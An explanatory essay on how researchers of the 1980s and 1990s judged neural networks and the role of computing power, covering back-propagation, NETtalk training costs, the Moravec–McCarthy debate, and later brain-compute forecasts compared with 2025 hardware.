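# How researchers of the 1980s and 1990s judged neural networks and the role of computing hardware

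## What were neural networks, and what machines ran them?

A neural network is a program or device made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns its behaviour from examples, through many small changes to the strengths of its connections, rather than having that behaviour written out in advance. Researchers took the idea from the nervous system in the 1940s, built the first working versions in the 1950s, mostly turned to other work around 1970, and returned in large numbers in the 1980s. In the summer of 1987, about 2,000 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego.

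The revival brought two disagreements that lasted through the 1990s. The first was whether neural networks would ever handle hard problems, such as understanding speech or recognising objects in a picture, or would stay limited to the small demonstrations of the day. The second was whether slow computers or missing ideas held back artificial intelligence as a whole. Neural networks have since come to dominate the field, but people writing in 1988 did not know that they would. To judge what they wrote, we need to know what their networks did and how much arithmetic their computers could do.

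### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products, and puts out a number that depends on the total. In the oldest version, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described in 1943, the output was 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 if it did not. Liu (2024) recounts in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* that McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can compute any rule that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. A suitable set of connections therefore exists for any such rule, but finding it from examples is a separate and much harder problem.

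Units usually come in layers. The inputs feed the first layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last one gives the answer. Any layer between the inputs and the output layer is called a hidden layer. Hidden layers let a network compute functions that a single unit can't, such as "exclusive or", which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the four cases are the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are opposite each other. A single unit can only draw a straight line and answer 1 on one side of it, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Two hidden units can draw two lines, and the output unit then answers 1 in the strip between them.

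Back-propagation, which came into wide use in 1986, trains networks that have hidden layers. Training starts from random weights. The program feeds in an example whose right answer is known, and numbers pass forward, layer by layer, to the output. The program then measures the mismatch between the output and the right answer as a single number, the error E, usually a sum of squared differences. For each output unit, it calculates how fast E would change as that unit's total input grew. It passes these figures back along the connections, multiplying each by the connection's weight. For each hidden unit, it adds up the figures that arrive and multiplies the sum by how steeply the unit's output responds to its total input, which gives the same figure for that unit. From these figures the program calculates the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is how fast E rises as that weight grows. It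 then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces E.

new w = old w − λ × ∂E/∂w

Here λ sets the step size. The method needs units whose output rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope.

In a small example, one input, fixed at 1, feeds one hidden unit through a weight of 0.5, and the hidden unit feeds one output unit through a weight of 1. With the standard sigmoid, the hidden unit outputs 0.622 and the output unit 0.651. Suppose the right answer is 1. If the error is half the squared difference and λ is 1, the step raises the second weight to 1.049 and the first to 0.519. The output rises only from 0.651 to 0.659, which shows why a network must be trained on its examples many times.

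Back-propagation applies steepest descent, an old numerical method, to networks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) pointed this out and added that steepest descent often converges very slowly near a minimum, where other textbook methods did far better. Some of the training time of the period therefore came from the choice of method, and could be reduced by changing the method as well as by using a faster machine.

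### The field before 1980

The first neural network to attract wide attention was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It had a rule for learning its weights from examples, but the rule worked only for a single layer. Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986) explained in *How to Make a Billion Connections* that when a signal passes through several perceptrons in a row, it is hard to tell which of them contributed most to a wrong answer, and so which weights to change. Back-propagation solves this problem. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. By then the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge and rules into programs explicitly. Its best-known products were expert systems, which developers built by watching human experts at work and turning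 their methods into rules.

It is unclear how much Minsky and Papert's book caused the decline, and the accounts from the 1980s are recollections. According to a 1989 account by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Minsky and Papert showed that the perceptron could not do the exclusive or, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) then largely dropped neural networks for symbolic processing, and the "wilderness years" followed. But the same account dates those years from 1960, nine years before the book. Bernard Widrow, who directed the study, was also an interested party because he had co-invented one of the learning rules of the early 1960s. Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, among others, still developed network models during those years.

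### Counting in interconnects

Engineers in the 1980s called a connection an interconnect. They measured a network's size by its number of interconnects, and a machine's speed by the number of interconnects it could process per second. Ordinary computers were measured in other units, such as words of memory and millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

Connections account for nearly all of a network's computation. Each connection requires a multiply-and-add every time the network runs, while each unit adds only a few operations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calculated that with ten connections per unit, and four operations to produce the unit's output, the connections take two and a half times as much work as the units. Real networks had far more than ten connections per unit. Fully connecting two layers of 4,096 units, for example, gives about 16.8 million connections for 8,192 units. Connections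 also took up most of the memory. Bailey and Hammerstrom, who wanted to build a machine for a million units and a billion connections, found that the number of connections mattered more than the number of units, because the weights and their addresses would fill most of the chip.

The unit was also attractive because it applied to animals. The DARPA panels could put a computer and a fly on the same chart, with the fly at about a billion interconnects a second.

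In the winter of 1987–88 one of those panels collected figures for the machines that researchers were using or hoped to use soon. The sizes and speeds in the table come from the overview of the panels' work, and the prices come from the panel's own chapter.

| Machine | What it was | Largest network (interconnects) | Speed (interconnects per second) | Price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | Personal computer | 100 thousand | 25 thousand | 5,000 |
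| Symbolics | Workstation for Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI | 10 million | 35 thousand | 100,000 |
| ANZA | Add-on board for a personal computer | 500 thousand | 45 thousand | 10,000 |
| DEC VAX | Minicomputer | 32 million | 100 thousand | 300,000 |
| Sun 3 | Engineering workstation | 250 thousand | 250 thousand | 20,000 |
| TRW Mark III | Several microprocessors on a shared bus | 1 million | 500 thousand | 75,000 |
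| Transputer* | Board of linked processors | 2 million | 3 million | 4,000 |
| Butterfly | Parallel computer, 64 processors | 60 million | 8 million | 500,000 |
| Delta 1* | Add-on board for a personal computer | 1 million | 10 million | 15,000 |
| Warp | Parallel computer, 10 processors | 320 thousand | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | Parallel computer, about 64,000 very simple processors | 64 million | 13 million | 2 million |
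| Odyssey | Signal-processing board from Texas Instruments | 256 thousand | 20 million | 15,000 |
| Cray X-MP | Supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million | 4 million |
| MX-1/16* | Experimental machine with 16 signal processors | 50 million | 120 million | 300,000 |

\* Projected performance.

The Cray cost two hundred times as much as the Sun 3 and ran two hundred times as fast, so both did the same amount of arithmetic per dollar. Boards built around signal-processing chips, which were already sold to other customers for fast multiplication and addition, did more arithmetic per dollar than either.

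These figures are rough. A second table from the same panel gives the PC/AT 160 thousand interconnects a second, more than six times its figure above, and the VAX 2 million, twenty times its figure above. The panel warned that a quoted speed might or might not include the time to fetch the numbers from memory or to compute the sigmoid, and advised readers to trust only differences of orders of magnitude. The MX-1/16, at the top of the list, was still only partly proven. The parallel machines were also limited because their processors could pass messages only along certain routes, and a network in which every unit connects to every other needs a great many messages.

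### An example: NETtalk

The best-known demonstration of the period was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. Its input was a seven-letter window that slid along the text, and it was trained to identify the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in all. These connected to 80 hidden units, which connected to 26 output units. The network had 18,320 connections and an adjustable threshold for each of its 309 units, for a total of 18,629 weights.

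In one experiment the network trained on 1,024 words of transcribed informal speech and got 95% of the sounds right after 50 passes through the text. The time this takes on a given machine follows from a simple formula:

training time = (weights × examples per pass × passes × c) ÷ speed

The speed is in interconnects per second, and c accounts for learning taking more computation than running. Running the network takes one pass through the weights, while learning takes that pass, a backward pass, and an update to each weight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory put c between two and five, a range it derived for learning rules simpler than back-propagation, but makers of neural hardware reported similar figures. *Digital Systems for Artificial Neural Networks*, a 1989 survey by Atlas and Suzuki, listed the Delta board at 10 million connections per second with fixed weights and 2 million while learning,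 a factor of five. The figures for a successor to the ANZA board were 6 million and 1.8 million, a factor of a little over three.

The least certain number in the following estimate is the count of examples. At five characters to a word, including the space, 1,024 words make about 5,000 positions of the window, or 250,000 over 50 passes. Multiplying by the 18,629 weights gives about 4.7 billion interconnects, before allowing for learning. The panel's two tables agree on the Sun 3 and the Cray, so they are the safest machines to use. At 250 thousand interconnects a second, the Sun 3 would need 5.2 hours for the forward sweeps alone, and between 10 and 26 hours for the whole training. The Cray would need a minute and a half for the forward sweeps, and between three and eight minutes in all.

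In a larger experiment, Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested a network with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 common words, on a dictionary of about 20,000 words. It got 77% of the sounds right, and five training passes through the dictionary raised that to 90%. With about 27,800 weights and an assumed seven letters per word, the same formula gives an estimated time for the five passes of between two and four and a half days on the Sun 3, and between 13 and 32 minutes on the Cray. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that the more words the network learned, the better it pronounced new ones. In later, unpublished work, Sejnowski trained a network with a wider window on 18,000 of the words, and it got 92% of the sounds right in the other 2,000.

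Researchers seldom trained a network only once, because back-propagation can settle on a mediocre set of weights. Atlas and Suzuki described the usual remedy, which was to train again from other random starting weights and keep the best result. Ten runs of the smaller experiment would occupy a Sun 3 for four to eleven days. A researcher who also wanted to vary the number of hidden units would have to repeat those runs for each number.

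These estimates depended heavily on how many passes through the training examples a network would need, and nobody had a good theory of that. The DARPA panel used the rule of thumb that a network needs as many passes as there are examples, so doubling the data quadruples the work. The rule roughly fits a network that learned to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, which took about 290 passes through 104 examples. For NETtalk, the rule would have called for some 5,000 passes when 50 were enough, and training on the Sun 3 would have taken at least six weeks instead of a day or so.

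## Did AI researchers think they needed faster computers?

Researchers who trained neural networks in the 1980s had reason to want faster computers, but most AI researchers did not train them. The best-known of that majority thought the field lacked ideas, or knowledge in a form that programs could use. The roboticist Hans Moravec disagreed. He argued from the early 1970s that computers were far too slow for AI, and over the next 25 years he repeatedly recalculated how much faster they needed to be. His Stanford adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field in the 1950s and founded the university's AI laboratory, wrote a reply.

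### Moravec's case for raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with early attempts at powered flight. Birds had shown that heavy things could fly, but an aircraft with a weak engine is extremely hard to design. With a strong enough engine, almost anything flies, and designers can then learn the fine points of aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes. Moravec thought AI researchers were still working with weak engines. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed but computers were too slow to run them, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist.

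He estimated the shortfall in two ways, the first based on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending the brain a picture of a million points ten times a second. He assumed that the brain then applied about 1,000 simple operations to each picture, such as subtracting from every point the average of its neighbours, which brings out edges. That makes 10,000 operations on whole pictures every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the figure to 100,000 because a program could skip the uninteresting parts of a picture.

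The other estimate was based on how many different states a system could reach in a second. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could carry out any of 32 instructions on any of 16 registers and 262,144 memory locations, which is a choice among 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits. Many sequences of instructions end in the same state, so he put the machine at no more than 10 million bits a second. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each free to switch on or off every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He put the gap at a factor of about a million.

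This second comparison is uneven because Moravec counted components in the brain but instructions in the computer. He recognized the problem and calculated that if engineers could rewire a processor's 100,000 switching devices for each new task, it would reach a trillion bits a second by the same formula, only 40 times less than the brain. Most of the original gap therefore came from the way a general-purpose computer works rather than from slow parts.

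Moravec then asked when the missing power would be affordable. In 1976 a small computer a little weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 when ordered in quantity, so a million of them, enough to match the brain, would have cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as processors went into stoves and cars, and tenfold in the five years after that, so that a computer to match the brain would cost a million dollars in about 1986. His later figures show no such fall. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) rated the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS and put the price of 1 MIPS in 1990 at $1,000. The 1990 price bought a complete personal computer and the 1976 price only a processor and memory, but that difference can't account for the missing thousandfold fall.

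In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of his 1976 essay, Moravec (1978) accused his colleagues of sweeping the question "under the rug". Early researchers had suspected that their machines were much too small, he wrote, but the thought became unwelcome because it made AI look impractical and might cost it funding. He noted that the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 and cost around $10 million.

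### McCarthy's answer

McCarthy (1976) replied to the essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a file dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the increase Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include" the millionfold increase.

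These statements are consistent, because a fast computer may be the quickest way to find the right program even if a slow one could run it. McCarthy did reject the claim that brute-force solutions were already known, calling it "simply false".

McCarthy used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue that more than speed was missing. If seeing a picture takes 1,000 operations and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, it could see one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model, the KL-10, would cut the job to 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw correctly but very slowly.

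This is a strong objection, and Moravec's essay answers it only in part. He had argued that faster machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and a researcher who waits two days for each result can't compare many. Memory was also an obstacle. The 160-second figure applied only if there was enough storage, and a PDP-10's main memory held about 1.2 million bytes, so a single million-point picture would nearly have filled it. But McCarthy's challenge was about whether a working method existed in 1976, and neither point shows that one did.

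McCarthy also read Moravec's essay as recommending neural networks because animals have them. He called that a fallacy, since a designer can build things that evolution could never reach. He then wondered whether he had misread the passage. He had indeed misread it, as Moravec was only explaining why animals came to rely on nerves rather than hormones.

McCarthy continued to say that ideas had to come first. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, traced his remarks in old magazines and newspapers for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He found that McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and that it might take five to 500 years. In a later page of questions and answers, *What is artificial intelligence?*, McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier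 had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that other people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy had thought existing computers were sufficient and had asked for "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". He did not mention that, according to the documents, McCarthy had also granted that the shortest path might need the extra computing power.

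### How the estimate grew

Moravec's figure for the brain rose tenfold with each major revision.

| Year | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Basis | When people could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 10¹² | A million PDP-10s | $1 million in about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A home computer before 2030 |

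The dates in the second row come from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he made them conditional on computers continuing to improve at the same rate. In 2004 he recalled the forecast as being about a $10,000 personal computer, ten times the price in the book.

The version of 1998 is the easiest to check. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing before it sends anything to the brain. Each of the million fibres that leave it reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the picture. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina reports about ten times a second:

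100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

The weakest step is multiplying by 100,000 to scale up from the retina to the brain. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but textbooks give it an area of about eleven square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and his estimate would drop to roughly 3 × 10¹², close to his starting figure in 1976.

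Anders Sandberg, who reviewed Moravec's paper for the journal that published it, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is a flat, highly specialised tissue and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Sandberg (1998) proposed scaling by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure was one or two orders of magnitude too small, although his own numbers imply that it was too large by that amount. He also estimated the brain's computing power by counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons, which gave 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one, but conceded that the retina might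 be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

A spread from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ moves a forecast's date less than one might expect. Moravec believed that computing power was doubling every year by the late 1990s, and at that rate a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. If the doubling slows to once every two years, the same error shifts it by more than thirteen.

Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine with special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody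 had measured that efficiency, though, so he could have explained a different result by guessing a different efficiency.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec based his forecast for AI on computing power, so he had to explain why the field had gained so little from decades of faster machines. He argued that AI researchers hadn't had those machines. In 1998 he estimated that general computing power had grown a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

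According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI researchers' computers stayed at about the same speed from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the mid-1960s, defence spending that followed the first Soviet satellite paid for $10 million machines. As the number of researchers grew, laboratories moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Speed began to rise once prices could hardly fall further, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years, programs learned to transcribe speech and robots drove long distances on roads.

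Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist, reviewed the paper alongside Sandberg. Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher had. If progress depended on the typical machine, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best machine, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had used much more than 1 MIPS, and Hanson recalled that some had used Connection Machines before 1990. The machines the DARPA panel listed in the winter of 1987–88 partly support Hanson, since they ranged from personal computers to a Cray.

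In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that built the Connection Machine, and tried to run his robot's mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. He wrote half a dozen versions but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors were kept waiting for messages. His desktop workstation did 20 MIPS. He wrote that other AI laboratories hardly used their Connection Machines. He blamed the long stall mainly on money, and to a lesser extent on the belief of McCarthy and others that AI did not need more computing power, which they had passed on to generations of students.

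Moravec answered the question about firing researchers with a small model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. An ordinary workstation would reach that speed in year 20. If the whole budget went to ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each, they would have that speed in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck. This conceded that progress depends on the number of experimenters as well as on their machines. Hanson pointed out that the model gave no rule for how the two combine, so it couldn't show which was scarcer.

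### Knowledge as the bottleneck

The leaders of symbolic AI had a different explanation for slow progress. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the main promoter of expert systems, argued in 1977 that a program's power came chiefly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He was not discussing processor speed, but on his view a faster machine would not help a program with too little knowledge. A 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent AI researcher, thought expert systems rested on twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical because computing got cheaper. They thought important advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

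Hanson used the knowledge view to challenge Moravec's evidence. Moravec's best cases were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processor speed. These researchers had chosen fields that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress there to the large amount of knowledge that somebody would have to enter. If they were right, progress in chess or speech recognition gave no reason to expect progress in the other fields to track computer speed.

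Moravec replied that McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, founders of symbolic AI, had made a "giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether researchers could gather that much knowledge quickly enough to keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous machines, but repeated that under current conditions computing power was the "pacing factor".

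Moravec's paper contained material for a better answer to Hanson's objection. Moravec wrote that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned new typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992 Sphinx II, a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon University, learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings of volunteers. If a program can learn what it needs from examples, faster computers can partly make up for a lack of knowledge. But in 1998 the evidence for this came from recognising letters and sounds, while Hanson's researchers worked on reasoning and language, so his objection still stood.

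### Waltz's estimate

David Waltz took a position between the two camps. He was a professor at Brandeis University and a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, so he had an interest in the sale of fast computers. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (*Daedalus*, Winter 1988), he wrote that nobody should be surprised that the "puny machines" of AI had failed to show intelligence. Even so, he expected hardware to be the easiest part of the problem.

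Waltz's calculation used an estimate of the brain's speed by Jack Schwartz, another contributor to the same issue. A $4 million Connection Machine processed about 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second, and by Schwartz's estimate the brain was twenty million times faster. Five of the machines would cost $20 million, as much as the most expensive supercomputer of the day, and the brain would still be four million times faster. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed at a thousandfold gain every ten years, and at that pace a $20 million machine would match the brain's speed by 2012. Memory would take longer. Schwartz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion in 1988, about ten times the national debt by Waltz's reckoning. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for thirty-five years, and if that continued, the same memory would cost $20 million by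 about 2017.

Waltz's date of 2012 is close to Moravec's of 2010 for a $10 million machine, but mostly by coincidence. Waltz thought the brain was far more powerful than Moravec did, and he offset this by assuming that hardware would improve faster. Moravec's long-run trend was a thousandfold gain in about twenty years, while Waltz assumed the same gain in ten, a target he took from a government programme.

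Waltz thought the work that followed the hardware would be slower. Researchers had no science of how a mind is organised, and they could not write the software by hand because rules never cover every case. The rule that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, birds with their feet in cement, and endless others. An intelligent system would have to learn much of its structure from experience. It would need some built-in organisation to start from, as infants have, and might then take twenty years to mature, as people do. Waltz wrote that all this would probably last well beyond 2017.

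Waltz also argued that the choice between faster computers and better ideas might be a false one, because the machines researchers have limit the methods they are willing to consider. AI had settled on step-by-step search through possibilities because it was easy to program on an ordinary computer. Neural networks, and systems that compare a new case with every case in memory, were so slow on such machines that researchers seldom built them on any scale. If he was right, slow hardware was one cause of the shortage of ideas, and McCarthy's Einsteins might have needed better machines to find the right ones.

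### How typical these forecasts were

Moravec and Waltz were unusual in giving dates. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, though he knew of other forecasts that the collection left out. All three extended trends in computer power. Muehlhauser concluded that the over-optimism of the 1950s and 1960s had taught most experts to avoid the subject. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems that could earn money in narrow jobs.

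He also found a 1972 survey, which may be a better guide to ordinary opinion in the field. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. He knew of no similar survey until 2005, so there is little evidence of how opinion changed while Moravec was making his case. Three forecasts by two men who both thought hardware mattered can't show what the field as a whole believed in the 1980s.

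### The forecasts and the machines of 2025 and 2026

By Moravec's own account, his 1988 forecast for a large machine came true about six years early and for less money than he had predicted. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second, enough to match the figure *Mind Children* gave for the human brain. No humanlike program followed. Moravec's 2004 note contains two possible excuses, that roboticists could not use such machines and that he had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold in the meantime. The second excuse is awkward because an estimate raised before anyone can test it is hard to refute.

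The 1998 forecast has also come true if each arithmetic operation on a graphics card counts as one instruction. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. By Nvidia's figures it does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, which would equal Moravec's 100 million MIPS. Moravec, however, was measuring the speed of general-purpose computers, which can follow any program. The main processor of a 2025 desktop computer manages at most several hundred thousand MIPS, less than a hundredth of his figure. A graphics card reaches its full speed only when thousands of calculations follow the same steps at once, as they do in nearly all the work of a neural network.

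Waltz's date was less accurate. At list price, $20 million would buy 10,000 of those cards, with nothing left for the computers to hold them. Waltz counted in bits, and by that measure the cards would together process about 3 × 10¹⁹ a second. That is less than half of Schwartz's figure for the brain, even thirteen years after the date Waltz gave.

By 2026 the leading AI systems could hold a conversation, write working software and solve problems in research mathematics, though robots were still far behind people at ordinary physical work. Capable AI had arrived within a few years of Moravec's hardware, but this is only limited support for his forecast, because companies trained these systems with far more computing power than a home computer has. xAI trained its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations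 a second. Their combined power was about a million times Moravec's figure for the brain. He had foreseen in 1998 that large computers "at the factory" would do the learning and pass the results to smaller ones, but he imagined the large ones as a thousand times as powerful as the machine in a robot.

The distinction between learning and running also applies to McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1976 were fast enough. A language model with a billion weights is small by the standards of 2025. If a PDP-10 could process a million weights a second, which is a generous assumption, and had enough memory attached, it would produce a word about every 17 minutes. McCarthy had challenged Moravec to show this sort of slow but correct performance. Training the model on a trillion words would take the same machine about 95 million years, assuming that learning takes three times as much computation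 as running. A PDP-10 could therefore have run a modern program slowly, but nobody could have used one to find that program. As of 2026, it is still unknown whether people who understood intelligence well enough could write by hand a program that needs far less computation.

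## What did supporters of neural networks promise?

People who promoted neural networks in the late 1980s promised different things. Psychologists promised a better theory of the mind. Researchers who worked on learning had methods that solved small problems and hoped to extend them to large ones. Companies and their consultants promised products and sales. These groups also differed in how much they expected faster computers to help.

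### A different kind of computer

The psychologists set out their case in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues. Its first chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, opens by asking what makes people smarter than machines. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton wrote there that people are not quicker or more precise than computers, and that better software was only part of the answer. Unlike Moravec and McCarthy, they attributed people's advantage to the brain's architecture, which they thought was better suited to the tasks people are good at.

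They argued that those tasks require a person to weigh many considerations at once. McClelland described reaching from his keyboard for the knob of a clock radio near a coffee mug. The shape of the knob, the positions of the mug and the terminal, and the joints of his arm all affected how he could reach it, and he ended up grasping the knob with his hand upside down. Understanding language is similar. In "I saw the sheep grazing in the field", the grammar allows the speaker to be the one grazing, but readers hardly notice this because they know that sheep eat grass and people don't. A computer that handles one consideration at a time slows down with each one added, whereas people get faster when they have more information.

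A network can weigh the considerations together. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see from one angle and then, suddenly, from another. Their network had 26 units and 138 connections. Two units stood for the two readings of the whole cube, and the others for details such as the orientation of one corner. Compatible units raised each other's activity, and rival units lowered it. When one reading gained a small lead, the units for all its details therefore became more active too. People looking at the drawing also see every corner flip at once.

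McClelland and colleagues called the development of such models "still in its infancy" and said that existing ones captured only simplified versions of what people do. McClelland (2009) still thought people were far better than the strongest machines at recognising objects, understanding language and planning. He was more satisfied in the abstract of a talk from about 2019, *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, where he recalled the question of 1986 and wrote that many of the machines' successes since then relied on mechanisms his group had promoted.

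That recollection is fair about learning by adjusting connections, but its claim about architecture is harder to settle. The successful networks ran mostly on graphics processors, which do thousands of operations at once but are still programmable digital machines that run the network as a program. Someone in 1986 who thought the answer was software could therefore argue that they were partly right.

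### The hundred-step argument

Feldman and Ballard, of the University of Rochester, had given the case for parallel machines a number. They made the argument in a 1982 paper, one of two that McClelland (1988) credited with introducing the term "connectionist models", and Feldman's group restated it in 1987. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds over each basic operation. If it takes five, then:

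0.5 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds per step = 100 steps

The best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were far less general, so the brain must do a great deal of work in each step. Feldman and colleagues added that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time available, too few for a complicated message. The critical information must therefore lie in the pattern of connections, which is why the approach is called connectionism.

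In *The Architecture of Mind* (1989), Rumelhart adopted the rule that a psychological theory should explain perception, memory retrieval or sentence comprehension in no more than about a hundred elementary steps in sequence. He was not asking for faster parts, since he estimated that electronic components were a million times as fast as neurons, and the brain makes up for the slowness of its neurons by having billions of them.

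The argument limits how many steps can follow one another, but it implies very little about how much work each step contains. Feldman's group put the brain at about 10¹¹ neurons, each with thousands of connections. If each neuron had a thousand connections, all active at every step, a hundred steps would require 10¹⁶ interconnects. The Cray X-MP, at 50 million a second, would need more than six years to simulate that half-second of thought. But a network that used 250,000 connections per step would also fit within the limit, and the same Cray could run it for a hundred steps in half a second, processing one connection at a time.

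The hundred-step argument also leaves out training. A person who names a picture in a hundred steps has already learned how to do it. A child who has been awake for twelve hours a day for five years has had time for about 16 billion such steps, and the argument gives no estimate of how many the learning took. Feldman's group had little reason to ask, because they treated learning as a way to improve networks that people had designed, "not as a replacement for analysis and design". They were short of hardware connections. A unit on a conventional chip seldom sent its output to as many as six others, and they knew of no research, including Bailey and Hammerstrom's, that came close to the thousands in the brain.

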